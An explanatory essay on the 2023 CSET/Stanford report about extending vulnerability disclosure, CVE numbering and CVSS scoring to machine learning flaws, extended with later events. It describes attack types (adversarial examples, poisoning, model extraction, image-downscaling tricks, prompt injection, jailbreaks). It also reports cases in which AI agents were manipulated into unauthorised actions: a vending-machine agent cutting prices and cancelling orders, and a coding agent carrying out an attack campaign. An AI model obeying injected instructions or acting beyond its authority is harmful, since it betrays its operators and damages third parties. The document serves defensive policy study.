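# The 2023 CSET and Stanford report on disclosing and managing machine learning vulnerabilities

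## What is the 2023 report, and what practices did it start from?

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, by Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), is a policy report on security weaknesses in artificial intelligence. It grew out of an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Stanford Cyber Policy Center held in July 2022. The software industry has spent decades building routines for finding, reporting, numbering and fixing security flaws. Workshop participants discussed whether those routines can also cover flaws in machine learning, or whether AI needs a separate system.

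Musser and colleagues argue that existing practices for handling vulnerabilities should be extended to AI. The participants saw real differences between AI flaws and ordinary bugs but did not think them large enough to justify a separate set of processes. Musser and colleagues also say that lawmakers and regulators should adapt cybersecurity law rather than treat AI security as an independent subject.

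### One bug, from discovery to publication

A flaw in React, a free code library that many websites use to build their pages, shows how the existing routines work. React lets a visitor's browser send requests to run certain functions on the website's server. In late 2025, Lachlan Davidson discovered that the server unpacked these requests unsafely. A stranger could send a specially built request and run their own code on the server without logging in.

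Davidson reported this privately on 29 November through a "bug bounty", a programme in which the technology company Meta pays outsiders for such findings. According to the React team's timeline in *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025), Meta's security staff confirmed the report the next day, and the developers had a fix by 1 December. They then told a few hosting companies and related open-source projects in confidence, which tested the fix and put temporary protections in place. On 3 December the team released corrected versions of the code and announced the flaw, but withheld the technical details until more sites had updated.

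This is coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which the finder tells the vendor privately and the public hears only after the vendor has had time to make a fix. The period of secrecy, called the embargo, lasted four days in this case. A widely used manual for CVD is *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017), from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has helped finders and vendors deal with each other since 1988. The guide divides the process into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and triage, remediation, public awareness and deployment. Its reason for the delay is that a public warning can give attackers the advantage until a remedy is available.

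React's announcement carried two labels. The first, CVE-2025-55182, is an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which gives publicly disclosed vulnerabilities unique numbers so that people can tell which one is being discussed. The programme's board reaffirmed in September 2026 that each independently identifiable vulnerability should have its own number, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026). CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the numbers. In the year of the workshop there were 260 CNAs in 35 countries, most of which could number flaws in their own products, according to SecurityWeek's *Over 50 New CVE Numbering Authorities Announced in 2022*. Meta assigned this number itself and had reserved it on 8 August, almost four months before Davidson's report, according to the record in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-55182* (2025).

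The second label was a score of 10.0, the maximum, on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard way to rate severity. An assessor answers a fixed set of questions, and a formula turns the answers into a number. In this case, every answer was the most severe option. An attacker could easily attack over the network, needed no account and no mistake by a user, and could reach beyond the faulty component. The possible damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data was high for all three.

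Websites remained at risk after publication until their owners installed the patch. In its copy of the record, *CVE-2025-55182 (GCVE-0-2025-55182)* (2025), Luxembourg's computer incident centre, CIRCL, lists the flaw as under active exploitation.

The system that handled this bug was already busy before anyone proposed adding AI flaws to it. In 2021 it received about 18,000 new CVE entries a year, according to *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a 2021 Stanford working paper by Dempsey and Grotto. By mid-November 2026, that year's count had passed 100,000, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). The routines that the workshop proposed extending to AI flaws now handle more than five times as many entries as in 2021.

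### What counts as an AI vulnerability

React's bug was a mistake in code, but security professionals define vulnerabilities more broadly. Musser and colleagues use CERT/CC's definition, under which a vulnerability is any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The cause can be a coding error, a design choice, a setting or an unexpected interaction between two systems. A model that does exactly what its training produced can therefore still be vulnerable, which is important to the argument that AI flaws belong in the existing system.

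The report also distinguishes an AI model from an AI system. The model is the set of numerical parameters that training produces. The system includes the model along with sensors, hardware, hand-written rules, and the software that prepares inputs. An AI vulnerability can lie in either, or in how they interact. For example, ordinary software usually processes a photograph before a model looks at it, and most machine learning libraries do this by default in a way that attackers can exploit. Safer functions exist, but a model trained on images prepared one way does not easily switch to images prepared another way, so fixing a flaw in the surrounding software can require changing the model.

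Attacks on machine learning fall into a few main types. One is the adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to make the model get it wrong. Researchers showed in 2018 that a few pieces of tape could make a vision system read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. Another team, which Dempsey and Grotto cite, changed a single pixel per image and reported fooling three neural networks on 64 to 72 per cent of the images it tried.

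Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. The usual example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages within hours of its launch. In model extraction, an attacker sends a model legitimate queries and uses the answers to build a copy. This can amount to theft of intellectual property, and the attacker can use the copy to practise adversarial examples for the original. Other attacks reveal private information about the training data. Model inversion reconstructs sensitive features of the data from what the model has retained, and membership inference works out whether a particular record was in the training set.

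That list omits two attacks on language models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model processes, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months after the workshop. Musser and colleagues mention jailbreaking only in an endnote about ChatGPT users working together on jailbreak prompts, and they do not discuss prompt injection.

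### The earlier Stanford case

In a working paper of November 2021, before the workshop met, James Dempsey and Andrew Grotto argued that AI flaws already fall within vulnerability disclosure and management. Dempsey is a lawyer and policy adviser at Stanford, and Grotto directs the Stanford programme that co-hosted the workshop. Their reasoning was that attacks on AI threaten the same three properties as any other attack: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Recovering training data breaks confidentiality. Poisoning and adversarial examples break integrity, because the system returns wrong results. If operators stop trusting those results, they may have to switch the system off, which makes it unavailable.

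If existing policies already cover AI, naming it in them looks redundant and could encourage people to treat AI as a separate policy area, but without an explicit mention many people will not realise that AI is included. Dempsey (2021) calls this a dilemma in a shorter article, *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, and favours naming AI explicitly, at least in the short run. There was some reason to think that not naming AI would fail, since 25 of 28 organisations in a Microsoft survey cited in the working paper lacked the tools to protect their machine learning systems from attacks or to detect and respond to them.

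Most of the paper's recommendations accordingly ask US agencies to write AI into work that they already had under way:

- The Department of Homeland Security should make clear that a 2020 directive, which obliges federal agencies to publish vulnerability disclosure policies, covers AI systems.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) should mention AI flaws in its guidance on disclosure and on the government's software supply chain. It should also build its planned AI risk framework as an extension of its work on other digital risks.
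- The White House budget office should follow through on a December 2020 order under which agencies had to review the AI they were using, and bring it into line with principles that included security or else retire it.
- A software bill of materials, which is an ingredients list for a program, should name any pre-trained models in the product, since their flaws can carry over into whatever developers build on them.

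Dempsey and Grotto were unsure whether CVE and CVSS, the existing systems for identifying and scoring vulnerabilities, could accommodate AI flaws, even if those flaws fit the definition of a vulnerability. *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) had explored this question as a thought experiment. Dempsey and Grotto concluded that organisations could start taking in and acting on reports of AI flaws before the numbering was settled.

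### The workshop and its eleven recommendations

Dempsey and four others organised the workshop eight months later. It brought together people from industry who worked on cybersecurity or tested their own companies' AI by attacking it, academics who studied such attacks, lawyers, and government officials responsible for AI. Seventeen people signed the resulting report. Their employers included Microsoft, Nvidia, DeepMind, the non-profit research contractor MITRE, the US government's cybersecurity agency (CISA) and several universities. Participants from OpenAI, Meta and Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic joined the discussion but did not help write the report.

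Musser and colleagues describe the report as a summary of the workshop's "general consensus", but this means only that a majority of participants endorsed the recommendations. Individual authors do not necessarily agree with each one. The report gives no vote counts, so readers can't tell which proposals had nearly unanimous support and which barely won a majority.

Most of the evidence of attacks came from laboratories. As of September 2022, Tay was the only case in MITRE's collection that looked like a real-world attack of a type that researchers study. Dempsey asked the group whether the danger was merely theoretical. Dempsey (2023) recalls in *Addressing the Security Risks of AI* that the participants from industry and government all said it was real, though some added that digital systems have so many other vulnerabilities that attackers did not yet bother much with the AI.

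The recommendations come under four topics:

- Extending cybersecurity to AI: organisations that build or deploy models should manage security risks over the whole life of the system (1.1). Researchers, security practitioners and AI organisations should experiment with extending existing processes to AI vulnerabilities (1.2). Researchers who study attacks on AI should consult those who work on bias and robustness (1.3).
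- Sharing information and changing culture: organisations that deploy AI should find ways to share what they learn about threats (2.1) and make security part of every stage of development (2.2). Those behind high-risk systems, which influence decisions on matters such as housing, credit, jobs and health care, must prioritise transparency (2.3).
- Clarifying the law: US agencies with authority over cybersecurity should explain how AI fits into their rules (3.1). Lawmakers need not, for now, amend anti-hacking laws such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to deal with attacks on AI (3.2).
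- Supporting research: people who study attacks on AI should work more closely with cybersecurity practitioners (4.1). Public research programmes should give AI security more weight, and pay for open-source tools (4.2). Governments should go beyond writing standards and provide test beds or enable audits (4.3).

Recommendation 1.2 makes the report's central claim and calls for people to "experiment". The participants thought CVE, CVSS and CVD were probably broad enough to cover many types of AI vulnerability, but not necessarily all.

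The report gives four reasons for that caution. First, a model's flaws arise from the interaction between its training data and training algorithm, so developers often cannot predict them before training. Second, removing a flaw may require expensive retraining or be impossible, and organisations may have to settle for mitigation, which only makes attacks rarer or less harmful. In a 2022 CSET paper, Lohn and Hoffman had already told the security community to expect slower and imperfect patches. Third, when developers keep retraining a model on new data, a flaw may be present one week and gone the next. Fourth, people disagree about what counts as an attack, since even an ordinary act like wearing sunglasses can make face recognition harder.

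### Social obstacles and technical ones

Most of the eleven recommendations concern habits and institutions, because the authors believe that the problems "may be as much social as they are technological". The one-page CSET *Summary of Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* says more bluntly that many of the challenges "are social, not technical".

Academics and companies have more incentive to improve performance than security, because they get credit for small performance gains. The default settings of popular machine learning libraries also favour speed over security. One workshop participant said that adding a model to a product takes two lines of code, while defending it can take hundreds. Several others said that AI flaws attract more attention than ordinary bugs, which gives companies a good reason to keep quiet about them and perhaps not to look for them at all. Security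 teams often lack the machine learning expertise to recognise an attack, and when they do recognise one, they have no trusted forum for telling other companies.

This is testimony from insiders, with little measurement behind it. The main figure is that research on attacking and defending AI makes up, by some counts, less than 1 per cent of academic work on AI, and Musser and colleagues concede that the analysis behind it may have missed some security topics. Still, the insiders were describing their own workplaces, and their account would explain why so few real attacks were on record. The blunt version in the summary claims too much, though, because Musser and colleagues also say it is uncertain whether these vulnerabilities can be fixed by technical means and unclear how far any general-purpose defence is possible. Better incentives could persuade more companies to search their models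 for flaws and disclose them, but the companies would still need ways to deal with the flaws they found.

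## What should happen when a machine learning flaw cannot be patched?

React's developers had a fix two days after Davidson's report, and the embargo gave them time to test and distribute it. Many flaws in machine learning models are different, because nobody knows how to remove them or because removing them costs more than the owner will pay. Keeping such a flaw secret until a patch exists could mean keeping it secret forever. The workshop participants disagreed about whether this makes secrecy more or less valuable.

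### Why models are harder to fix than code

A programmer who understands a bug in React can point to the lines that cause it, but a model's flaws arise from the way its training data and training algorithm interact, so no particular lines cause them. Testing is a weak safeguard, since nobody can try every input that a user might send. Many software flaws arise when a program mistakes a user's data for code. Programmers deal with these flaws by keeping the two apart, but Musser and colleagues note that the techniques for doing so generally do not carry over to models.

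Retraining a model to remove a flaw can be expensive and can make the model worse at its ordinary work. It also rarely comes with a guarantee that no new flaw has appeared. "Patch" is hard to define, because a model can sometimes meet a formal definition of a patch and still contain the flaw. Flaws in the software around the model are often easier to fix, because a developer can filter the inputs without changing the model.

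Some of that surrounding software, such as the default image-processing functions, is nevertheless hard to change once a model depends on it. A model takes images of a fixed size, so a program first shrinks each photograph, and the fast default methods use only some of its pixels. For example, shrinking a picture from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 200 by 200 by keeping one pixel from each 5-by-5 block uses only 40,000 of the million pixels. An attacker who alters only that 4 per cent can leave the photograph looking normal to a person while the model receives a different picture. Developers can easily choose safer functions before training, but switching afterwards is hard. Musser and colleagues say that decisions about the security of training data and about which existing model to build on are also hard to change later, so they recommend (in 2.2) that developers consider security at every stage.

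An organisation may also send a central model to many devices and let each one fine-tune it (train it a little further) on local data. The copies then differ, so an attack or defence that works on one may fail on another.

People disagree about what counts as an attack. Someone in sunglasses may be hiding from a face recognition camera or just shading their eyes, and the image does not show which. A similar dispute arose in June 2026 over Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. A company that decides what counts as a flaw in its own product has an interest in defining flaws narrowly.

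### Patch, remediation and mitigation

Suppose a burglar can fool a face recognition lock by wearing glasses with a certain pattern. A patch would be a new version of the model that the glasses don't fool. Remediation means removing the flaw in any way, whether by patching the model or by going back to a lock with a key. Mitigation leaves the flaw in place but makes it less useful to the burglar, for example by requiring a PIN as well as a face.

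Musser and colleagues complain that machine learning engineers do not generally make these distinctions, and that the lack of a shared vocabulary slows policy decisions. They expect more owners of AI systems to keep running them despite known flaws, as administrators of ordinary software sometimes do when a patch is difficult or slow to install. The owner then has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and with AI that judgement may have to hold for the product's lifetime.

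### Lohn and Hoffman's advice

Four months before the workshop, *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) examined what this means for disclosure. Lohn also helped organise the workshop, and the two lists of differences overlap. Both say that patching is difficult and that a flaw can be specific to one user's copy. *Securing AI* adds that many systems are inherently vulnerable, meaning that the vendor knows of a flaw and cannot or will not fix it. It also says that proof-of-concept exploits (working demonstrations of an attack) are less useful to real attackers in machine learning than in ordinary software.

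Lohn and Hoffman's evidence on patching came from the image classifiers and language models of the time. The winning entry in a competition to defend image classifiers against subtle noise patterns cut accuracy from 79 to 62 per cent. It needed additional training on more than a billion images, and the attacks still worked more than half the time. OpenAI found that a bug had let some test questions into the training data for its language model GPT-3, but decided that the bug was not serious enough to justify retraining, at an estimated cost of $4.6 million. The bug wasn't a security flaw, but retraining to fix one would have cost about as much. A defence against one attack can also make another attack easier. Lohn and Hoffman give the example of a model that becomes better at spotting hidden tanks but easier to trick into seeing tanks that aren't there.

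Lohn and Hoffman conclude that responsibility will shift from vendors to users. They compare this to running old software that its maker no longer supports. In the 2017 WannaCry attack, Britain's National Health Service was badly exposed because it still ran Windows XP systems for which no patch was available. Disclosure guidance mostly covers how and when to tell the vendor, but a vendor who cannot fix a flaw can do little with the information. They therefore want people who find flaws to tell users and their security teams as well. A phone's owner, for instance, can turn off face unlock or keep sensitive data off the device.

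Lohn and Hoffman also want disclosures to include exploits more often. With ordinary software, a security team can check which version it has installed and look up whether that version is vulnerable. This doesn't work if every user's model is slightly different, so the team may have to run the attack to find out. Lohn and Hoffman thought publishing exploits was fairly safe because the attacks were so unreliable. A pattern painted on a mobile missile launcher might hide it from a model in most frames of a video, but one frame from a bad angle could reveal it. This part of their advice depends on how unreliable attacks were in 2022, and it becomes riskier if attacks improve.

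### The dispute over secrecy

Musser and colleagues record the workshop's disagreement in two endnotes. One participant suggested that flaws without a patch might call for more secrecy, since publishing them makes exploitation more likely without giving the vendor a fix to distribute. Another thought that users should hear about the inherent flaws in systems they use, so that they can take precautions in time. On this view, an embargo benefits society mainly by encouraging vendors to produce a patch, so the case for it is weaker if no patch is coming.

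The participants reached no consensus on whether or how to change coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), but many said that transparency should not extend to publishing every vulnerability. Some also pointed out that companies have little incentive to discuss flaws they cannot fix, though that doesn't establish whether staying silent does any good.

Suppose 1,000 companies use a model with an unpatchable flaw, and attackers who know about the flaw successfully attack one in ten unprotected companies a year (these numbers are invented). If the finder publishes, the attackers will certainly know, but some companies will protect themselves. No company will protect itself if the finder keeps quiet, though the attackers may never discover the flaw. The two sides therefore need to settle how many companies would protect themselves after publication and how likely attackers are to discover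 the flaw on their own.

| Chance that attackers find the flaw unaided | Share of companies that protect themselves once told | Expected breaches a year under secrecy | Expected breaches a year under disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 20 | 50 |
| 80% | 50% | 80 | 50 |
| 20% | 90% | 20 | 10 |

In the first row, secrecy gives a 20 per cent chance of 100 breaches, or 20 on average. Disclosure leaves 500 companies exposed to attackers who know the flaw, and a tenth of them, or 50, are breached. In this simple model, disclosure does less harm whenever the percentages in the first two columns add up to more than 100, regardless of the number of companies or the attackers' success rate.

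The case for secrecy weakens over time. If attackers have a 20 per cent chance of finding the flaw in each year that it stays secret, the chance that they know it reaches 59 per cent by the fourth year. At that point secrecy leads to about 59 breaches a year, compared with 50 under disclosure. An embargo of a few days, unlike a permanent one, avoids this problem.

A middle course is to warn users privately. If leaks raise the chance that attackers know of the flaw from 20 to 30 per cent, and half of the companies protect themselves, the expected number of breaches is 15, fewer than under either policy in the first row. React's developers did something similar when they told a few hosting companies in confidence. Private warnings work only if the finder or vendor knows who the users are and there are few enough of them to keep a secret.

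The example leaves out one argument for secrecy and one for disclosure. Publication may attract more attackers than would ever have found the flaw alone, while secrecy takes pressure off the vendor to look for a better defence. Still, the participants seem to me to have disagreed less on principle than the endnotes suggest. Someone thinking of a flaw that users can do nothing about will favour secrecy, while someone thinking of face unlock on a phone will favour disclosure.

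### Can developers fix prompt injection and jailbreaks?

Prompt injection and jailbreaks are the attacks that matter most for today's language models, and neither has a complete fix. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection has none. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection completely with "parameterised queries", which ensure that the database never treats what a user typed as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because they process their instructions and the material they read as one stream of text and predict what comes next. If a job applicant hides the words "approve this CV" in a CV, the model may follow them.

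David C expects that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and advises organisations to limit what a successful attack can achieve. One simple rule is to give a model no more privileges than the outsider whose material it is reading. An assistant would then have no access to sensitive tools while reading email from strangers. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

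Training has nonetheless reduced the problem a great deal, with much less loss of performance than in 2022. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models. GPT-Red earned rewards for successful prompt injections, while the defending models earned rewards for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The company found no loss in ordinary capabilities, unlike the classifier that lost 17 points of accuracy. But GPT-5.6 Sol was tested against the same attacker it had trained on, so a different attacker might do better. One family of attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on an earlier model, and OpenAI says only that the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is below 10 per cent.

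Attacks hidden in outside material remain harder to stop than direct ones. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that a later OpenAI model scored 99.99 per cent against direct injection but 97.13 per cent against indirect injection. If the second figure is the share of attacks resisted, about one in 35 gets through, and an attacker with 24 independent tries would have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

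Jailbreaks also show both progress and remaining risk. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on the model. Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic could not check nationalities quickly, so it suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the model returned the next day.

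The suspension removed the danger by withdrawing the product. The classifier only mitigates the danger. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and Anthropic says that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is "probably impossible". The trade-off had eased somewhat by September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Fable 5.1, reports fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

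Lohn and Hoffman's advice to inform users fits prompt injection much better than jailbreaks. The potential victims of prompt injection are the people who run the system. Warning them makes sense because they can restrict the system's tools, and attackers already know the general method. With a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. Publishing a working jailbreak gives the public little it can use for protection, while reporting it privately lets the developer train a classifier against it.

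### Are the attacks still confined to laboratories?

Lohn and Hoffman's case for publishing exploits relied on attacks being brittle, which is no longer a safe assumption. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. After practising on a simulated copy, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. In a separate test against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human testers.

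Those were the company's own tests, but widely used products have had similar flaws. Cross describes EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's office assistant, 365 Copilot, that let an attacker extract data without the user doing anything. Criminals and governments also misuse models. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) recalls a campaign, disrupted by Anthropic in 2025, in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly thirty organisations. The model carried out most of the operation on its own, so its safeguards had failed to prevent the attack.

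Prompt injection has far fewer recorded incidents. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, put it first in its 2026 list of risks to language model applications. Yet Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to prevent such attacks, so few reach a public database. That is plausible, but the records would look the same if attackers seldom tried. The claim that exploits are too unreliable to be dangerous has become much less credible, but it is still unclear how often attackers use them.

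### Shorter embargoes for ordinary software

AI has meanwhile changed the case for keeping conventional bugs secret. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (November 2026), Anthropic announced that it would give software makers less time before it publishes the flaws it reports to them. For reports made from 1 January 2027, the period falls from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity, and to 45 for all others. The change covers flaws that AI helps to find in ordinary software, and sets no deadline for jailbreaks or other flaws in Anthropic's own models.

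Anthropic gives two reasons. Models can now help write fixes, so makers need less time. It is also increasingly likely that when one model can find a bug, someone else's model will find it too. In terms of the worked example, attackers are now more likely to find a flaw unaided, so each extra day of secrecy is less valuable.

A system like GPT-Red can also search for flaws in AI models, so the argument about rediscovery applies equally to them. The argument about faster fixes doesn't apply where no fix exists. Anthropic will, as an exception, agree a longer timetable with the vendor for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, but it still assumes that a fix will come eventually.

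## Can existing vulnerability records and reporting channels handle AI flaws?

Once an embargo ends, the flaw needs a public record, and the people it affects need to be told. Recommendation 1.2 of the workshop report is to try the existing tools for this: CVE numbers, CVSS scores and coordinated disclosure. Recommendation 2.1 is to add trusted forums where companies share what they learn about attacks. Musser and colleagues warn companies not to hand AI vulnerabilities to their existing security teams without giving those teams extra training and resources.

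### Nearly empty records

In September 2022, Musser and colleagues knew of only one CVE entry about a flaw in a machine learning model. That entry, CVE-2019-20634, concerned the spam filter in an email security product from Proofpoint. An attacker could use model extraction to copy the filter and then find messages that would get past the original.

That count may miss one case. In 2020, *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* pointed to CVE-2019-8760, a Face ID flaw that Apple fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple released no further details, so outsiders can't tell whether the flaw was in the model itself.

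Collections of incidents also held few relevant cases. MITRE's list had 15 entries, of which only the attack on Tay was a real-world attack of a familiar type. The AI Incident Database, which relies on public reports, had tagged four incidents as deliberate. One was a clear case of data poisoning, which corrupted an algorithm's image results for "Jewish baby stroller". The other three were the 2010 "flash crash" in share prices, a blockchain problem that had nothing to do with AI, and a deepfake made to warn people about deepfakes.

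Musser and colleagues think MITRE's list is probably a severe undercount, because companies fear the publicity. Workshop participants heard that some companies may not look for flaws at all. No one kept a standard inventory of which organisations used which models and datasets, so even a well-documented flaw would have been hard to trace to the affected systems.

### A CVE number for an algorithm

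Giving a vulnerability a CVE number creates work for government agencies and companies. US government rules require agencies to patch "known" vulnerabilities, which usually means those in the National Vulnerability Database, where every entry must have a CVE number. Companies' scanning tools also rely on these numbers, looking up the CVEs for each program version they find.

Jonathan Spring and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon asked in the 2020 paper what would happen if machine learning flaws entered this system. They began with algorithms, for which CERT/CC already had a test case. In note VU#425163, CERT/CC warned that attackers can cause arbitrary mistakes in classifiers trained by gradient descent. This is the standard way to train a neural network, and it repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors. The note had a CERT/CC number but no CVE number.

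Read literally, the CVE rules of the time called for assigning a CVE to an AI flaw. An issue was supposed to count as a vulnerability if it violated a product's security policy, and an acceptable error rate could serve as that policy. If the flaw was in a shared design, the number of CVEs depended on whether there was a safe way to use the design. Programs that mishandled decimal numbers each got their own CVE, because programmers knew how to handle such numbers properly. Nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so one CVE would cover every system trained that way.

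CVE-2004-2761 set a precedent by covering an algorithm, MD5. MD5 turns a file into a short fingerprint, and attackers had learned to make different files with the same fingerprint. But the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, publishes a specification for MD5 and can act as its "vendor" for CVE purposes. Developers could also switch to a stronger algorithm. Gradient descent has no owner and, according to the paper, had no known secure substitute. A CVE for gradient descent would alert everyone who runs a neural network, but no one would be responsible for a fix.

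Severity scoring also went badly. Spring and colleagues tried to score the note with CVSS, which requires scoring the reasonable worst case. Because an algorithm can be part of almost anything, they had to consider an attacker tricking a car's autopilot into changing lanes and crashing. The score was 10.0, the same as React's bug, even though they assumed no loss of confidentiality. They doubted that this was reasonable and suspected that the problem was CVSS, which people who work on medical devices and industrial controls also complain about.

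Several CERT/CC analysts thought the note belonged instead in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which lists types of mistake, while a CVE number identifies a particular mistake in a particular product. The analysts pointed out that gradient descent has no owner and that attackers can't reach every model. Many organisations also require staff to promptly fix anything with a CVE number, which nobody could do here. Spring and colleagues were unsure whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change.

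### A CVE number for a model

A trained model is much more like an ordinary product, since it has versions and may stay in use for years. For their second thought experiment, Spring and colleagues imagined an entry called "CVE-tee", based on a T-shirt whose printed pattern hid its wearer from two widely used image-recognition models.

Advice could now be more specific. An operator who needs to detect people could switch to infrared cameras, because a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed shirt, or require people on site to wear a uniform. But developers had rebuilt and adapted the two models many times, and someone would have to work out which versions shared the flaw. Every model known at the time was also vulnerable to an attacker who understood its defences, so every new model would have an open CVE from release. Researchers who thought this reflected badly on their work might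 stop sharing their models.

The paper expected at most several hundred CVE entries for AI flaws a year, compared with about 20,000 CVEs of all kinds in 2019, so volume was not the main obstacle. Conflicting disclosure customs were a more serious problem, because researchers who attack models usually publish without warning anyone. They had produced over 1,900 papers since 2014. If one of those papers led to a CVE number for a widely used product, the vendor would have had no time to prepare before the flaw became public.

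Ownership of an AI model has become harder to settle. Musser and colleagues note that one organisation may own the base model, another the fine-tuned version, and a third a patent on the training algorithm. Under the CVE rules, a product's owner generally decides what counts as a vulnerability, which doesn't help when ownership is unclear.

### The CVE programme looks to applications

The programme began working on these questions informally. A couple of extra meetings about AI turned into a regular group, and in August 2024 the board asked it to draft a charter for members to vote on (CVE Program, 2024). The group then surveyed its members on which AI cases should receive CVE numbers. The January *CVE Board Meeting Notes* describe the answers as "surprisingly mixed" (CVE Program, 2025). The group was still trying to agree on the difference between a model, a system, an architecture and a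 parameter.

By the end of April, the group had a first draft of an "AI Playbook" and a proposal to add AI tags to CVE records (CVE Program, 2025). The board discussed the draft playbook on 1 October. The draft was meant to help organisations that release AI products decide when a flaw needs a CVE number, and it concentrated on prompt injection and on bugs in the code that loads models. According to the CVE Program, the group stressed that most issues arise in the applications of models, not in the models themselves. The board had not yet decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. The programme does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.

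The chipmaker NVIDIA makes a similar argument on its developer site. Some model file formats can carry malicious code that runs when somebody loads the file. Switching to a safe format removes the risk, so NVIDIA says the CVE belongs to the software that loads the model. It also attributes jailbreaks to an application's failure to detect or limit hostile prompts, since the model is applying its parameters as trained. NVIDIA raises one possible exception, a model with a backdoor created by poisoned training data.

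This approach solves much of the ownership problem, because an application has a vendor and a version number. For example, CVE-2025-10875 covers a prompt injection flaw in every version of a Salesforce programming tool before 1.11.6, according to CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*. The entry cites a general category, CWE-1427, for failures to neutralise input to language models. A researcher at the security company Praetorian submitted that category in June 2024, and an AI working group contributed to it, according to the same source. The general problem therefore has a CWE category, as the CERT/CC analysts had wanted for gradient descent, and the Salesforce flaw has a CVE.

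However, NVIDIA's reasoning is narrower than the workshop report's definition, which also covers models that work exactly as trained. The approach works poorly when one jailbreak succeeds in hundreds of applications built on the same model. Each vendor could add its own filter, but the model's developer may be the only one able to deal with the cause.

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, examined how AI flaws appear in CVE entries from 2021 to 2025. The study used several AI agents, some proposing labels and others criticising them, to sort entries into "Non-AI", "AI Supply Chain" and "Adversarial AI", and then to classify the adversarial entries further. Separating the last two groups matters because a bug in a library that loads models is conventional work for the CVE programme. A large number of supply chain entries would therefore reveal little about whether the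 programme can handle attacks on a model's behaviour.

### Competition from ordinary bugs

AI flaws also compete for attention with the ordinary bugs that AI now finds. In spring 2026, the analyst Jerry Gamblin forecast 70,135 new CVEs for the year, up from 48,171 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). By mid-November, the actual total had already far exceeded his forecast.

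More than 700 people registered for the CVE Program's July forum on AI and vulnerability reporting. Some participants said they were receiving ten times as many reports as before, many of them well-written duplicates or false alarms (CVE Program, 2026). AI helped them draft records and reproduce bugs, but many teams still had growing backlogs. Daniel Larson of CISA said that AI tools were finding bugs in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who should assign the CVE number.

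Vulnerability analysts disagree about how daunting this is, Cybersecurity Dive reported in August. Gamblin told the forum that talk of an apocalypse does harm, since only a small fraction of CVEs need urgent action. Several speakers wanted to prioritise fixes by evidence of real attacks. That is sensible for ordinary bugs, but it would give prompt injection a lower priority because so few incidents are on record.

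The CVE Program has also designed a six-month trial in which leading AI companies could assign CVE numbers themselves. The *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires a human to validate each finding. If the software's vendor is already a CNA, the AI company must let the vendor assign the number. Otherwise, the company must wait 72 hours before assigning one, in case the vendor prefers to use another CNA. The pilot is aimed at bugs that AI companies find in other people's software, so it doesn't settle how to number flaws in their own models.

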